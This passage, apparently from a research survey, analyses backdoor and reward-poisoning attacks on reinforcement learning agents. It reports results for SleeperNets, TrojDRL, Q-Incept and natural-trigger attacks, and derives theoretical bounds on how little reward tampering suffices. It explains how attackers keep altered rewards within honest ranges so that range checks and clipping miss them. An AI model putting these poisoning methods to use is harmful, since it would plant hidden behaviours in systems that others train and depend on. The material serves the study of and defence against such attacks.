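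The earlier attacks also kept most of their clean return under the cap, even where they failed to implant a backdoor. On Highway Merge, *SleeperNets* earned 15.14, TrojDRL 15.11 and Q-Incept 14.85. An engineer who checks only the clean return would have trouble telling a failed attack from a successful one.

### How few steps the capped attack needs

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on Q\*bert at progressively lower budgets.

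| Budget | Triggered steps | ASR | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 45,000 | 100% | 18,381 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 100% | 17,749 |
| 0.05% | 7,500 | 100% | 17,937 |
| 0.03% | 4,500 | 98.3% | 16,573 |
| 0.01% | 1,500 | 21.1% | 16,374 |

The attack still worked at 0.03%, the budget at which uncapped *SleeperNets* reached 100% on the same game. Keeping rewards in range therefore required few or no extra poisoned steps once the attacker could rewrite actions. The sharp drop at 0.01% suggests that the network still needs a minimum number of examples.

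The minimum was much higher on CAGE-2. Q-Incept's ASR rose from about 31% at a 0.5% budget to 93% at 1% and 100% at 1.5%. The other two attacks had ASRs below 6% at every budget up to 2%.

Rathbun and colleagues also tested Q-Incept without its action changes, keeping its choice of steps and its rewards. On CAGE-2 with a budget of 1%, this version never exceeded an ASR of 5%. The rewritten actions therefore account for almost all of the attack's success on that task.

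The attack also works on deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn action values and reuse old records many times. Old alterations can lose their effect as the policy changes, so the attacker altered records as the learner drew them from storage. On Q\*bert, the ASR was 92.6% with a budget of 0.5% and 88.5% with a budget of 1%.

Other attacks also use rewards from within the normal range. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding the target action with the largest reward seen during an early phase of training, and they force that action on some steps. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes BAFFLE, an attack on recorded datasets that replaces actions and raises their rewards to a high quantile of the dataset's rewards. *CS-GBA* (2026) gives the 75th percentile as an example of a suitable reward. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) adapts Q-Incept to a controller for mobile phone networks by storing made-up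 records of the target action with rewards between −1 and 1.

### Range checks, clipping and normalization

A defender who knows the honest range can flag any reward outside it:

$$D(r)=\begin{cases}\text{tampered} & \text{if } r<L \text{ or } r>U\\ \text{accepted} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This check produces no false alarms if $L$ and $U$ are correct. On Q\*bert, it would catch the rewards of −5 and +6 and a TrojDRL penalty of −1, but it would miss Q-Incept entirely. For the cart, with a range of −20 to 1, it would flag a bonus of 6 for driving forward but accept a reward of −8 for braking.

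A reward can be within the allowed range and still be wrong for its step. In their work on untrusted simulators, Rathbun and colleagues note that rewards are probably deterministic, so defenders could check them for tampering.

Clipping replaces any reward below $L$ with $L$ and any reward above $U$ with $U$. Training code often clips rewards anyway to keep learning stable. The effect depends on the bounds. For example, clipping to between −1 and 1 would leave TrojDRL's original rewards unchanged, even in a game with no negative rewards.

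Clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 turns TrojDRL's $+c$ and $-c$ into 1 and 0 if $c$ is at least 1, so the target action keeps a small advantage. With *SleeperNets*, the target action can lose even that advantage. In the cart's open aisle, dynamic poisoning gave rewards of about −6.4 for driving forward and −8.9 for turning left, and clipping turns both into 0.

Setting $\alpha=1$ may have put *SleeperNets* at a disadvantage in the capped tests. Rathbun and colleagues chose this value to make the reward changes as large as possible, but it subtracts all the future value from the bonus. With $c=1$, the reward for the target action falls to 0 or below whenever the discounted value of the next state is at least 1. A smaller $\alpha$ might have worked better, but it would not have solved the one-decision task, where even the largest allowed bonus is too small.

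Q-Incept's rewards already lie within the range, so clipping to the true bounds doesn't change them.

Normalization helps only if it limits the altered rewards relative to the honest ones. Dividing every reward by 10 divides every value gap by 10, so the same action remains the best. Rescaling by the lowest and highest recorded rewards can even help the attacker. If the lowest is −5 and the highest is 6, honest rewards of 0 and 1 become about 0.45 and 0.55, while the altered rewards span the range from 0 to 1. A safe range therefore has to come from the reward code or from data the attacker couldn't alter. Rathbun and colleagues tested a cap on the attacker's rewards, but their results do not show how well each kind of normalization works.

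### Steps, size and access

On Q\*bert, the attacks show how far an attacker can trade one kind of tampering for another.

| Attack | Budget | Allowed rewards | Recorded actions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets, no cap | 0.03% | unlimited | left alone | 100% |
| SleeperNets, capped | 0.3% | 0 to 1 | left alone | 55.6% |
| Q-Incept | 0.03% | 0 to 1 | rewritten on about half of triggered steps | 98.3% |

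Access to the recorded actions made up for the smaller rewards, but ten times as many steps did not. To use that access, the attacker has to change stored data after the episode and train a second network alongside the victim's. On the same computer, Q\*bert training ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept and 1,038 with *SleeperNets*, a slowdown of about 30% that a victim might notice.

Better knowledge of the task can help the attacker further. On Highway Merge, the second network has little time to learn which actions are good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a network already trained on the honest task, the ASR rose from 61.6% to 93.4% with the same 10% budget. Preparing such a network requires access to the victim's task before the attack begins, a demanding assumption that BadRL also makes.

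## What is the least total reward change that theory allows?

A cap on each reward limits the size of a single change. Theorists have also asked how small the sum of all the changes can be. They mostly study attackers who alter only rewards and aim for policy replacement, which uses no trigger. When such an attack is possible, the total can often grow as slowly as the square root of the length of training. A backdoor attacker may need less, because they decide how often the learner meets a triggered state. But none of the theorems establishes how many steps an attacker must alter when the learner is a neural network.

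### The minimum-cost problem

Let $R$ be the honest reward function, $\hat R$ the altered one and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the policy the attacker wants. In their 2020 work, Rakhsha and colleagues look for the smallest alteration that makes this policy the best by a margin $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R-R\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\rho(\pi^{\dagger})\ge\hat\rho(\pi)+\epsilon\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi$$

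Here $\hat\rho$ is a policy's average reward per step under the altered rewards. Without the margin, the target policy might tie with another policy, and the learner could learn either.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state. For a task with 10 states and 4 actions, this reduces the number of constraints from $4^{10}-1=1{,}048{,}575$, one for every other policy, to 30.

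They also prove that the problem always has a solution if rewards can take any value, and that its cost lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\chi\rVert_{\infty}\le\lVert\hat R-R\rVert_p\le\lVert\chi\rVert_p,\qquad \chi(s,a)=\left[\frac{\rho(\pi^{\dagger}_{s\to a})-\rho(\pi^{\dagger})+\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^{+}$$

The policy $\pi^{\dagger}_{s\to a}$ follows the target everywhere except in state $s$, where it takes action $a$. The numerator is what the learner would gain from that one departure, plus the margin. The denominator $\mu(s)$ is how often $\pi^{\dagger}_{s\to a}$ visits $s$, and $[x]^{+}$ replaces negative numbers with 0. $\alpha$ measures how much the possible next states overlap between any two state-action pairs. In a simulator without randomness, two pairs that lead to different states have no overlap, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the lower bound is trivial.

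This measure counts the change to each entry of the reward function once, which suits a learner that plans with the whole function. For a learner that is still exploring, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) uses the running total of the changes. The paper covers both kinds of learner and concludes that an attacker can easily teach any target policy under mild conditions.

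### Why the total can grow slowly

An attacker who pays a bonus for every target action has to keep paying for as long as training lasts. Lowering the rewards of the other actions is cheaper in the long run, because the payments shrink as the learner stops choosing them. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore leave the target actions' rewards untouched. The smallest penalty that works for any other action is

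$$D^{*}(s,a)=\left[Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)-V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^{+}$$

The difference $Q-V$ is how much better action $a$ is than the target action if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The formula is exact if the return is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into an average reward per step. Any penalties that achieve the margin must be at least as large in every entry as those the formula gives, so the formula's solution minimizes both the largest penalty and the sum.

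The total then depends on how often the learner departs from the target policy. The theorems assume a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero. Under the altered rewards, the best policy is the target, and each departure loses at least some amount $m$. If the learner's accumulated loss after $T$ steps is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, then

$$\text{number of departures}\le\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{m},\qquad \text{total change}\le D_{\max}\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{m}$$

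where $D_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The best algorithms have an accumulated loss that grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, so the attacker's total does too. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 for a million steps and 10,000 for 100 million, so the average change per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. A more efficient learner is cheaper to steer.

PPO and most other deep-learning methods have no such guarantee, but Xu and colleagues made several of them learn poor policies by altering rewards on a small share of steps.

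### The cost of controlling one rare state

A rough calculation shows how the total depends on rarity. It uses invented numbers and isn't a theorem from any of the papers.

Suppose the attacker wants one action in one state. The value gap there is $g$, and the target action has to win by a margin $m$ on each visit. The attacker must therefore shift the difference between the two actions by $g+m$. In a run of $T$ steps, the learner visits the state about $T\mu$ times. If the attacker pays the full amount on every visit, the expected total is

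$$C\approx T\mu\,(g+m)$$

In the delivery cart example, the run lasts 10 million steps and the margin is 0.5. The gap is 1.5 in an open aisle and 13 in front of a shelf.

| Visitation frequency | Value gap | Visits | Change per visit | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 13 | 100,000 | 13.5 | 1,350,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.5 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 13 | 100 | 13.5 | 1,350 |

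If a state is visited a thousand times less often, the total reward change needed to control the policy's choice there is a thousand times smaller, but the change on each visit stays the same. Controlling a dangerous choice in a rare state takes far less total change than controlling a harmless one in a common state, but it requires larger individual changes, which a range check would be more likely to expose.

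The total can be lower than the formula suggests. Suppose the learner takes the target action with probability $q$, and the attacker splits the shift into a bonus $b$ for the target action and a penalty $g+m-b$ for the alternative. The expected change per visit is

$$q\,b+(1-q)(g+m-b)$$

The total reward change is smallest with only the bonus when $q$ is below one half, because the learner seldom collects it, and with only the penalty when $q$ is above one half. At $q=0.99$, a penalty alone changes the reward by 0.135 per visit in front of the shelf, compared with 13.365 for a bonus alone.

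Rarity stops helping once the learner has too few visits to notice the change. Suppose the return after each action varies by chance with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the learner tries both actions equally often. After $n$ visits, the estimated difference between the actions has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. For the margin to be twice that error, the learner needs

$$n\ge\frac{16\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

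With $\sigma=5$ and $m=0.5$, the attack needs 1,600 visits, so it would probably fail on the rare states in the table, which get only 100. Raising the margin to 2 cuts the requirement to 100 visits. In front of the shelf, the change per visit rises from 13.5 to 15, but the total needed to teach the action falls from 21,600 to 1,500. An attacker who wants to minimize the total should therefore make larger changes on fewer steps, until the changes become too conspicuous or the network has too few examples. A neural network probably needs more examples than this formula predicts, because it has to learn to recognize the state as well as estimate the value of each action.

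In Rakhsha and colleagues' formula for $D^{*}$, the margin $\epsilon$ applies to the average reward of the whole policy, so the margin on each visit to a state is $\epsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of steps the learner spends there. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the margin per visit is 0.1 in a state the learner visits on 1% of steps and 100 in a state it visits on 0.001% of steps. A learner that gets within 0.001 of the best average reward can ignore the rarer state unless a mistake there lowers its reward by at least 100. Guaranteeing control of a rare state can therefore require much larger changes than making the target action slightly better there.

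### What an attacker gains by watching the learner

The calculation assumes a fixed visitation frequency, but an attacker can also use rewards to change it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, compare fixed and adaptive attacks on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. A fixed attack alters the reward based only on the step itself, while an adaptive attack also uses the current table. The attacker knows the task and can read the table.

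They cap the change on each step at $\Delta$ and ask when the attacker can succeed. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest value gap the attacker has to overcome. The attack must fail in at least one target state if $\Delta$ is below $\Delta_2$, and a fixed attack is guaranteed to work if it is above $\Delta_3$:

$$\Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,g_{\max},\qquad \Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,g_{\max}$$

For a gap of 13 and $\gamma=0.99$, these thresholds are 0.065 and about 12.9. The lower threshold is so small because an attacker who shifts every reward by $\Delta$ can change an action's value by up to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\Delta$. Many small changes could in principle overcome a large gap, but altering every step would make the total reward change large.

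Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a corridor of five states with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk away from the goal. In this setup, $\Delta_2$ is 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132. With a cap of 0.2, the fixed attack left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 rounds. With a cap of 1, an adaptive attack took 30.4 rounds, and an improved version took 13. At a cap of 0.1, which is below $\Delta_3$, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, but the attacks still worked, so $\Delta_3$ isn't a sharp boundary.

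The figures of 9,430 and 30.4 come from attacks with different caps, but another experiment gave all the attacks a cap of 2 and varied the corridor's length from 3 to 12 states. The time needed grew exponentially with the number of states for the best fixed attack and linearly for adaptive attacks. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' theoretical bound is exponential in the number of states for the fixed attack, but polynomial for the adaptive attack in grid worlds with few target states.

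The adaptive attack is faster because it leads the learner to the states where the attacker wants to change its behavior. It begins with the target state farthest from the learner's starting point and uses temporary rewards to draw the learner there. A fixed attack depends on random exploration to reach that state. A backdoor attacker has less need to steer the learner, since they can add the trigger wherever the learner already is.

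Zhang and colleagues use "cost" for the number of rounds in which the learner's table disagrees with the target, so 30.4 is a number of rounds, not a total reward change. An attack could finish in few rounds by making very large changes to the reward.

### Attacks on unknown tasks

An attacker who doesn't know the task must learn about it while the victim trains. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) consider a series of $L$ learners that train one after another on the same task. The attacker gives the early learners rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Because no action is better than any other, these learners keep exploring, and the attacker records what happens. The attacker then works out penalties that would succeed in every version of the task consistent with the records, and applies them to the remaining learners.

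Rangi and colleagues attack a single learner in an unknown task without mapping how its states connect. Suppose the learner takes a wrong action with $k$ steps left in the episode. The attacker assumes that the target action would have led to the worst possible future and the wrong action to the best, and sets a reward low enough to reverse even that difference. The reward is

$$\hat r=\underline{r}(s,a^{+})-\epsilon-k\,(\overline r_{\max}-\underline r_{\min})$$

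where the underlined and overlined terms are cautious low and high estimates of expected rewards. If the cart's expected rewards range from −20 to 1 and 100 steps remain, a single wrong action would earn a reward of about −2,100. The total can stay low only because the learner soon stops taking such actions. For episodes of $H$ steps in a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Rangi and colleagues' bound on the total is

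$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha+1}\left(\epsilon+\sqrt{\log(HTSA)}\right)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is at least 1 and describes how the learner's losses grow with $H$. $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. As in the rough calculation, a larger margin $\epsilon$ lowers the bound on the total.

The table compares the bounds that Rangi and colleagues list for attackers who don't know the learning algorithm. They derived the first two from the earlier papers. $T$ counts steps in Rakhsha and colleagues' work and episodes in Rangi and colleagues' work.

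| Work | Task known to the attacker? | Rewards | What the attacker changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | yes | unlimited | rewards | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | no | unlimited | rewards | $\tilde O(T\log L+L\sqrt T)$ for $L$ learners |
| Rangi and colleagues | no | unlimited | rewards | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ |
| Rangi and colleagues | either | 0 to 1 | rewards | impossible on some tasks |
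| Rangi and colleagues | either | 0 to 1 | rewards and actions | $\tilde\Theta(\sqrt T)$ |

The 2021 bound is $T\log L/L+\sqrt T$ for each of the $L$ learners. Exploration therefore requires a large reward change per learner unless it is spread over many learners, and Rangi and colleagues note that the method doesn't work for a single learner.

The symbol $\tilde\Theta$ in the last row means that $\sqrt T$ is also a lower limit. Rangi and colleagues derive it from BARBAR-RL, an existing algorithm that tolerates corrupted data. If the total corruption is $C$, the algorithm's accumulated loss is on the order of $\sqrt T+C^2$. When $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, $C^2$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the learner still approaches the policy that is best without corruption, and the attack fails. This limit applies to attacks that must work against every efficient learner. A smaller total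 might be enough against a learner with no protection against corruption.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

These results don't establish which tasks an attacker can steer with little total reward change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues answer this for linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs. A linear MDP describes each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ with a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, called features. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$, and the probability of reaching each next state is also linear in the features.

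The attacker looks for altered weights $\theta_h^{\dagger}$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\ \epsilon$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\begin{cases}Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ge\epsilon+Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) & \text{for every other action }a\\ \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h^{\dagger}=\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h\\ \lVert\theta_h^{\dagger}\rVert_2\le\sqrt d\end{cases}$$

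The top two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits. The target action must beat every alternative, and its reward must stay the same, so taking it adds nothing to the total reward change. The last condition limits the size of the weights. Standard software can solve this problem.

The task is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^{*}>0$. In that case, the penalties work against any no-regret learner, and the total reward change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If $\epsilon^{*}\le0$, the task is intrinsically robust, and no attack whose total grows that slowly can work against every no-regret learner.

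The way a task's features tie its actions together can prevent an attack, even when the learner has no defense against tampering. As an invented example, suppose the cart can move at speed 0, 1 or 2, and its reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker who wants speed 2 can keep the reward there fixed and tilt the line so that lower speeds earn less. An attacker who wants speed 1 can't succeed, because the middle of a straight line is never higher than both ends. The best they can do is a flat line, which gives $\epsilon^{*}=0$.

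If each state-action pair has its own feature, the attacker can alter each reward independently, and only limits on size remain. Rangi and colleagues' two-state, two-step task is of this kind, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate that it has $\epsilon^{*}=-0.1$.

The proof that robust tasks resist attack uses one learner, a version of the LSVI-UCB algorithm. The original version fixes the regularization parameter at 1, but the proof requires it to grow during training, so the bound on the learner's losses grows with $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. One resistant learner is enough to show that an attack can't work against all learners, but another learner might still be easy to steer in the same task.

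Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give an attack for an unknown linear task, with a total of

$$\tilde O\!\left(d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4}\right)$$

The attacker first steers the learner toward the target policy, then uses the resulting episodes to estimate which penalties would keep it there. The bound holds only if the steering succeeds within about $\sqrt T$ episodes and several other conditions are met, including one on how the learner responds to the switch between the two stages.

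### How well the condition predicts attacks in practice

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on four standard tasks. In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wants a two-legged simulated robot to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wants the car to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, the attacker wants the pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the attacker wants the agent to fail to reach its goal.

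None of these tasks comes with a suitable set of linear features, so they used a neural network to learn one. The network gives different results each time it is trained. For each task, they collected 100 versions with $\epsilon^{*}>0$ and 100 with $\epsilon^{*}\le0$, then attacked learners in each version for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: total change levelled off | Attackable: learner adopted the target behavior | Robust: total change did not level off | Robust: learner did not adopt the target behavior |
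|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The match is close, but it concerns the learned versions of the tasks, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that the original tasks may not share the guarantee. The same robot had both attackable and robust versions, depending on how the feature network's training went, so robustness can't depend on the robot alone. The robust results also come from only one attack, and a different attack might still succeed.

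Errors in the attacker's or defender's model matter most near the boundary. In artificial tasks with $\epsilon^{*}$ between −0.1 and 0.1, adding noise to the reward weights reduced classification accuracy from 98% to 60% at the highest noise level, while accuracy stayed at 98% or above for tasks further from the boundary. But small errors in the features often changed the classification. This makes the test hard to apply to an ordinary deep-learning run, where the features keep changing.

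### What carries over to triggers

Part of this theory applies directly to backdoors. The change needed on each triggered step is again about $g+m$, however rare the trigger is.

The frequency, however, is now the attacker's choice. If the attacker adds the trigger on a share $\beta$ of steps, the rough total becomes

$$C\approx T\beta\,(g+m)$$

With no honest rewards competing in triggered states, the attacker can lower $\beta$ until the learner has barely enough examples.

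The theorems cover only states that the learner would visit without an attack, so they don't apply to triggered behavior. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that every policy visits every state with positive probability, but no policy visits a triggered state in the original task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues check only states that the target policy visits, which excludes triggered states for the same reason. The theorems also assume that the attacker can't alter observations.

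The $\sqrt T$ limit may not apply to backdoors either. In policy replacement, the learner keeps revisiting the states where the attacker changes its behavior, and unaltered rewards would undo the change if the attacker stopped. When a backdoor attacker stops, triggered states disappear from training. A learner that stores a separate value for each state would then keep its values for triggered states, and the attacker's total reward change would stay constant no matter how long training continued. A neural network can forget, because later updates change weights that triggered and ordinary states share. Like BadRL's existence theorem, the results on minimum total reward change don't give the number of examples needed to prevent this forgetting.

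The learner's features still matter. Suppose a linear learner has one extra feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present, whatever the action. Changing its weight raises or lowers the value of every action equally, so the best action stays the same. The attacker needs a feature that combines the trigger with the action, such as one that equals 1 only when the trigger is present and the cart drives forward. Deep networks can usually learn such combinations, which may be why this problem seldom appeared in the backdoor experiments.

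The totals in those experiments vary more than their poisoning rates. TrojDRL's reward changes on Breakout average about 0.00025 per training step. *SleeperNets*' changes on Highway Merge, with a budget of 0.25% and a bonus of 40, average about 0.1, not counting the corrections on preceding steps. *SleeperNets*' poisoning rate is 10 times TrojDRL's, but its average change is about 400 times as large. The tasks use different reward scales. Neither group tried to minimize the total, so smaller totals might have been enough.

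## Can reward changes do it alone, and are they needed at all?

The lowest published poisoning rates come from SleeperNets and BadRL. Both add a trigger to the observation as well as changing rewards, and BadRL also forces the action, so these rates don't measure the effect of reward changes alone.

An ablation in *UNIDOOR* gives a rough idea of how much the non-reward changes matter. Removing action tampering lowered the attack's overall performance score by 2.5%, 48.5% and 42.2% in three environments. Removing the module that adapts the backdoor reward during training lowered it by 38.7%, 53.3% and 85.2%. Both parts help, but the second test probably left a fixed backdoor reward in place, so it doesn't show what happens without reward changes.

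Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of reward changes from that of other tampering. In some, the attacker changes little or nothing except rewards, and in others the attacker leaves rewards alone. These experiments show that an attacker can implant a backdoor without changing any rewards, but not how few reward changes would be enough without other tampering.

### A trigger that is already there

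An attacker who can alter only rewards needs a trigger that the learner will see anyway. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) define such a trigger as a pattern that the environment can produce without tampering. In Breakout, it could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction. For the delivery cart, it could be a red pallet next to a blue barrel.

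The attacker then no longer controls how often the trigger appears. If the cart sees the pallet and barrel together on 0.002% of steps, a run of 10 million steps contains 200 such steps. The poisoning rate can't exceed 0.002%, even if the attacker alters the reward on all of them. It is hard to say whether 200 examples would be enough. SleeperNets went from failure to success on Highway Merge between 100 and 250 triggered steps, but Q-Incept mostly failed on Q\*bert with 1,500.

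Any visit that the attacker leaves unaltered also works against the backdoor, because the learner receives the honest reward there. Suppose the attacker alters a share $q$ of the visits, and each alteration shifts the comparison between the two actions by $x$ in favor of the target action. To overcome a value gap of $g$, the attacker needs

$$q\,x>g$$

With a gap of 13, each reward change must exceed 13 if the attacker alters every visit, 26 if the attacker alters half of them, and 130 if the attacker alters a tenth. Skipping visits reduces the number of changes but not their total size, which remains roughly the total number of visits times the gap.

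The learner's own behavior can also change how often the trigger appears. If the cart is penalized when it sees the pallet and barrel, it may learn to take another aisle, which leaves the attacker with fewer examples. Large bonuses could instead draw the cart toward the pallet and barrel.

A neural network may also generalize the backdoor to similar states, so one that learns to drive forward at the pallet and barrel may start doing so at a pallet alone. Training on lone pallets with unaltered rewards discourages this, but it may also weaken the backdoor. The proofs behind SleeperNets and Daze don't cover this case, because they assume that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task.

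The theory of policy replacement does cover this rare situation, since the learner reaches it without the attacker's help. The target policy would match normal behavior everywhere else. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also extend their test to a set of acceptable policies, so an attacker could require one action at the pallet and barrel and accept several actions elsewhere. All the policies in the set must visit the same states. Otherwise, the learner might prefer a route that leads to states where the attack can't work. Like the rest of the theory, the test doesn't show how many changes a neural network would need.

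### Experiments with natural triggers

Ashcraft and Karra tested a natural trigger in LavaWorld, a small grid where the agent must reach a green square by passing through a gap in a river of lava. They added a line of three lava squares, which sometimes formed a cross or T with the river. Once the agent saw this pattern, it earned a positive reward only for stepping into one of its lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

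This is close to a reward-only backdoor. Ashcraft and Karra didn't edit observations or force actions, but they redesigned the grid to control where the lava appeared. They don't report how often the pattern occurred in training, so the poisoning rate is unknown. The reward change was also far from minimal, because reaching the goal earned nothing once the agent had seen the pattern.

Ashcraft and Karra often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the training data contained the trigger. In the game Boxing, for example, they ran eight normal copies of the game alongside two in which they greyed out a corner of the screen and reversed the sign of the reward. The trained agent scored 52 on average in normal games and −60 in triggered ones. If all ten copies contributed equally, about 5 million of the 25 million training frames carried the trigger, compared with TrojDRL's 20,000 marked steps. The trigger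 in Boxing had to set off a losing style of play instead of a single action, which probably takes more examples. They also adjusted the mix until the agent learned both behaviors, and didn't look for the smallest share that would work.

In their third experiment, Ashcraft and Karra used a task in which four agents had to surround a fleeing one. They took a trained pursuer and continued its training with a new function that gave it positive reward for being one step away from surrounding the target and penalized it for completing the surround. After about 1.2 million frames, the pursuer often reached the near-surround position without going further. Only the reward function changed at this stage, but the new one applied throughout. The result looks more like policy replacement than a backdoor, since they report no clean return for this pursuer and an agent that avoids finishing its task has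 little normal behavior left to preserve.

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) used a trigger that appears for a single step and changes the agent's goal for the rest of the episode. Their agent normally crosses a grid with holes to reach the top right corner, but it is meant to go to the top left corner if it has seen a colored patch. It sees only the 3×3 area around itself, and its network has memory cells (an LSTM) that can record whether the patch has appeared. The patch isn't a natural part of the task, so this attack changes an observation as well as rewards.

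The agent did equally well with and without the patch when about half of the training episodes contained it. It received a nonzero reward only at the end of an episode. In a triggered episode, the attack swaps the +1 and −1 for reaching the two corners, so it alters at most one reward, by 2. Crossing the 17×17 training grid takes at least 16 moves, so even with half the episodes triggered, the attack would alter the reward on at most about 3% of steps.

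Yang and colleagues then tested the agent on grids of other sizes. The table shows how often it reached the correct corner.

| Grid | Normal agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 19×19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23×23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23, 23 holes | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
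| 27×27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On the empty 23×23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner without seeing the patch. All 1,000 trials on that grid were identical, so they count as one failure. Between about steps 23 and 30, the memory cells that respond to the patch drifted out of their normal range. Yang and colleagues also found sequences of ordinary observations that switched the backdoor off after the patch had appeared. Most accidental switches happened on grids that differed a lot from the training grid. These failures show that even with a distinctive trigger, a triggered behavior can spread to unmarked situations or disappear when it should be active. The risk is probably greater when the trigger resembles ordinary states.

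Natural triggers can also work without any reward changes. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-driving car controller designed to smooth out traffic jams. Their triggers were plausible combinations of vehicle speeds and positions that another driver could create. They retrained the finished controller on pairs of observations and actions, some of which matched the trigger with a harmful acceleration. The controller's normal performance fell by at most 1%. This shows that a network can learn such a trigger, but the attack taught the action directly rather than through rewards.

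### Steering a whole policy with rewards alone

The clearest reward-only results on deep learners come from policy replacement. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, steer a learner toward a policy of the attacker's choice without knowing the learning algorithm or how the environment works. The preprint, Xu and Singh (2023), *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the attack as a simple penalty:

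$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\Delta\cdot d\big(a,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the target policy, $\Delta$ is the largest penalty on a step, and $d$ is the distance between the learner's action and the target action, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the task has a short list of actions, $d$ is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. As in the theory, the attacker changes the reward less as the learner starts to follow the target policy.

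Xu and Singh tried random, moderately good and expert target policies. They measured success by the average distance from the target actions over all of training.

| Task | Largest penalty | Target policy | Average distance, no attack | Average distance, attack | Average reward change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot | 5 | expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
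| CartPole | 5 | random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole | 5 | expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper | 20 | random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper | 20 | expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d | 30 | random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d | 30 | expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

Acrobot and CartPole each have a few discrete actions, so the average distance under attack is also the share of steps with an altered reward. That share ranges from 2% to 24%, far above the rates in most backdoor papers. The changes are also large. CartPole's normal reward is 1 per step, so a penalty of 5 lowers it to −4, which a range check would catch.

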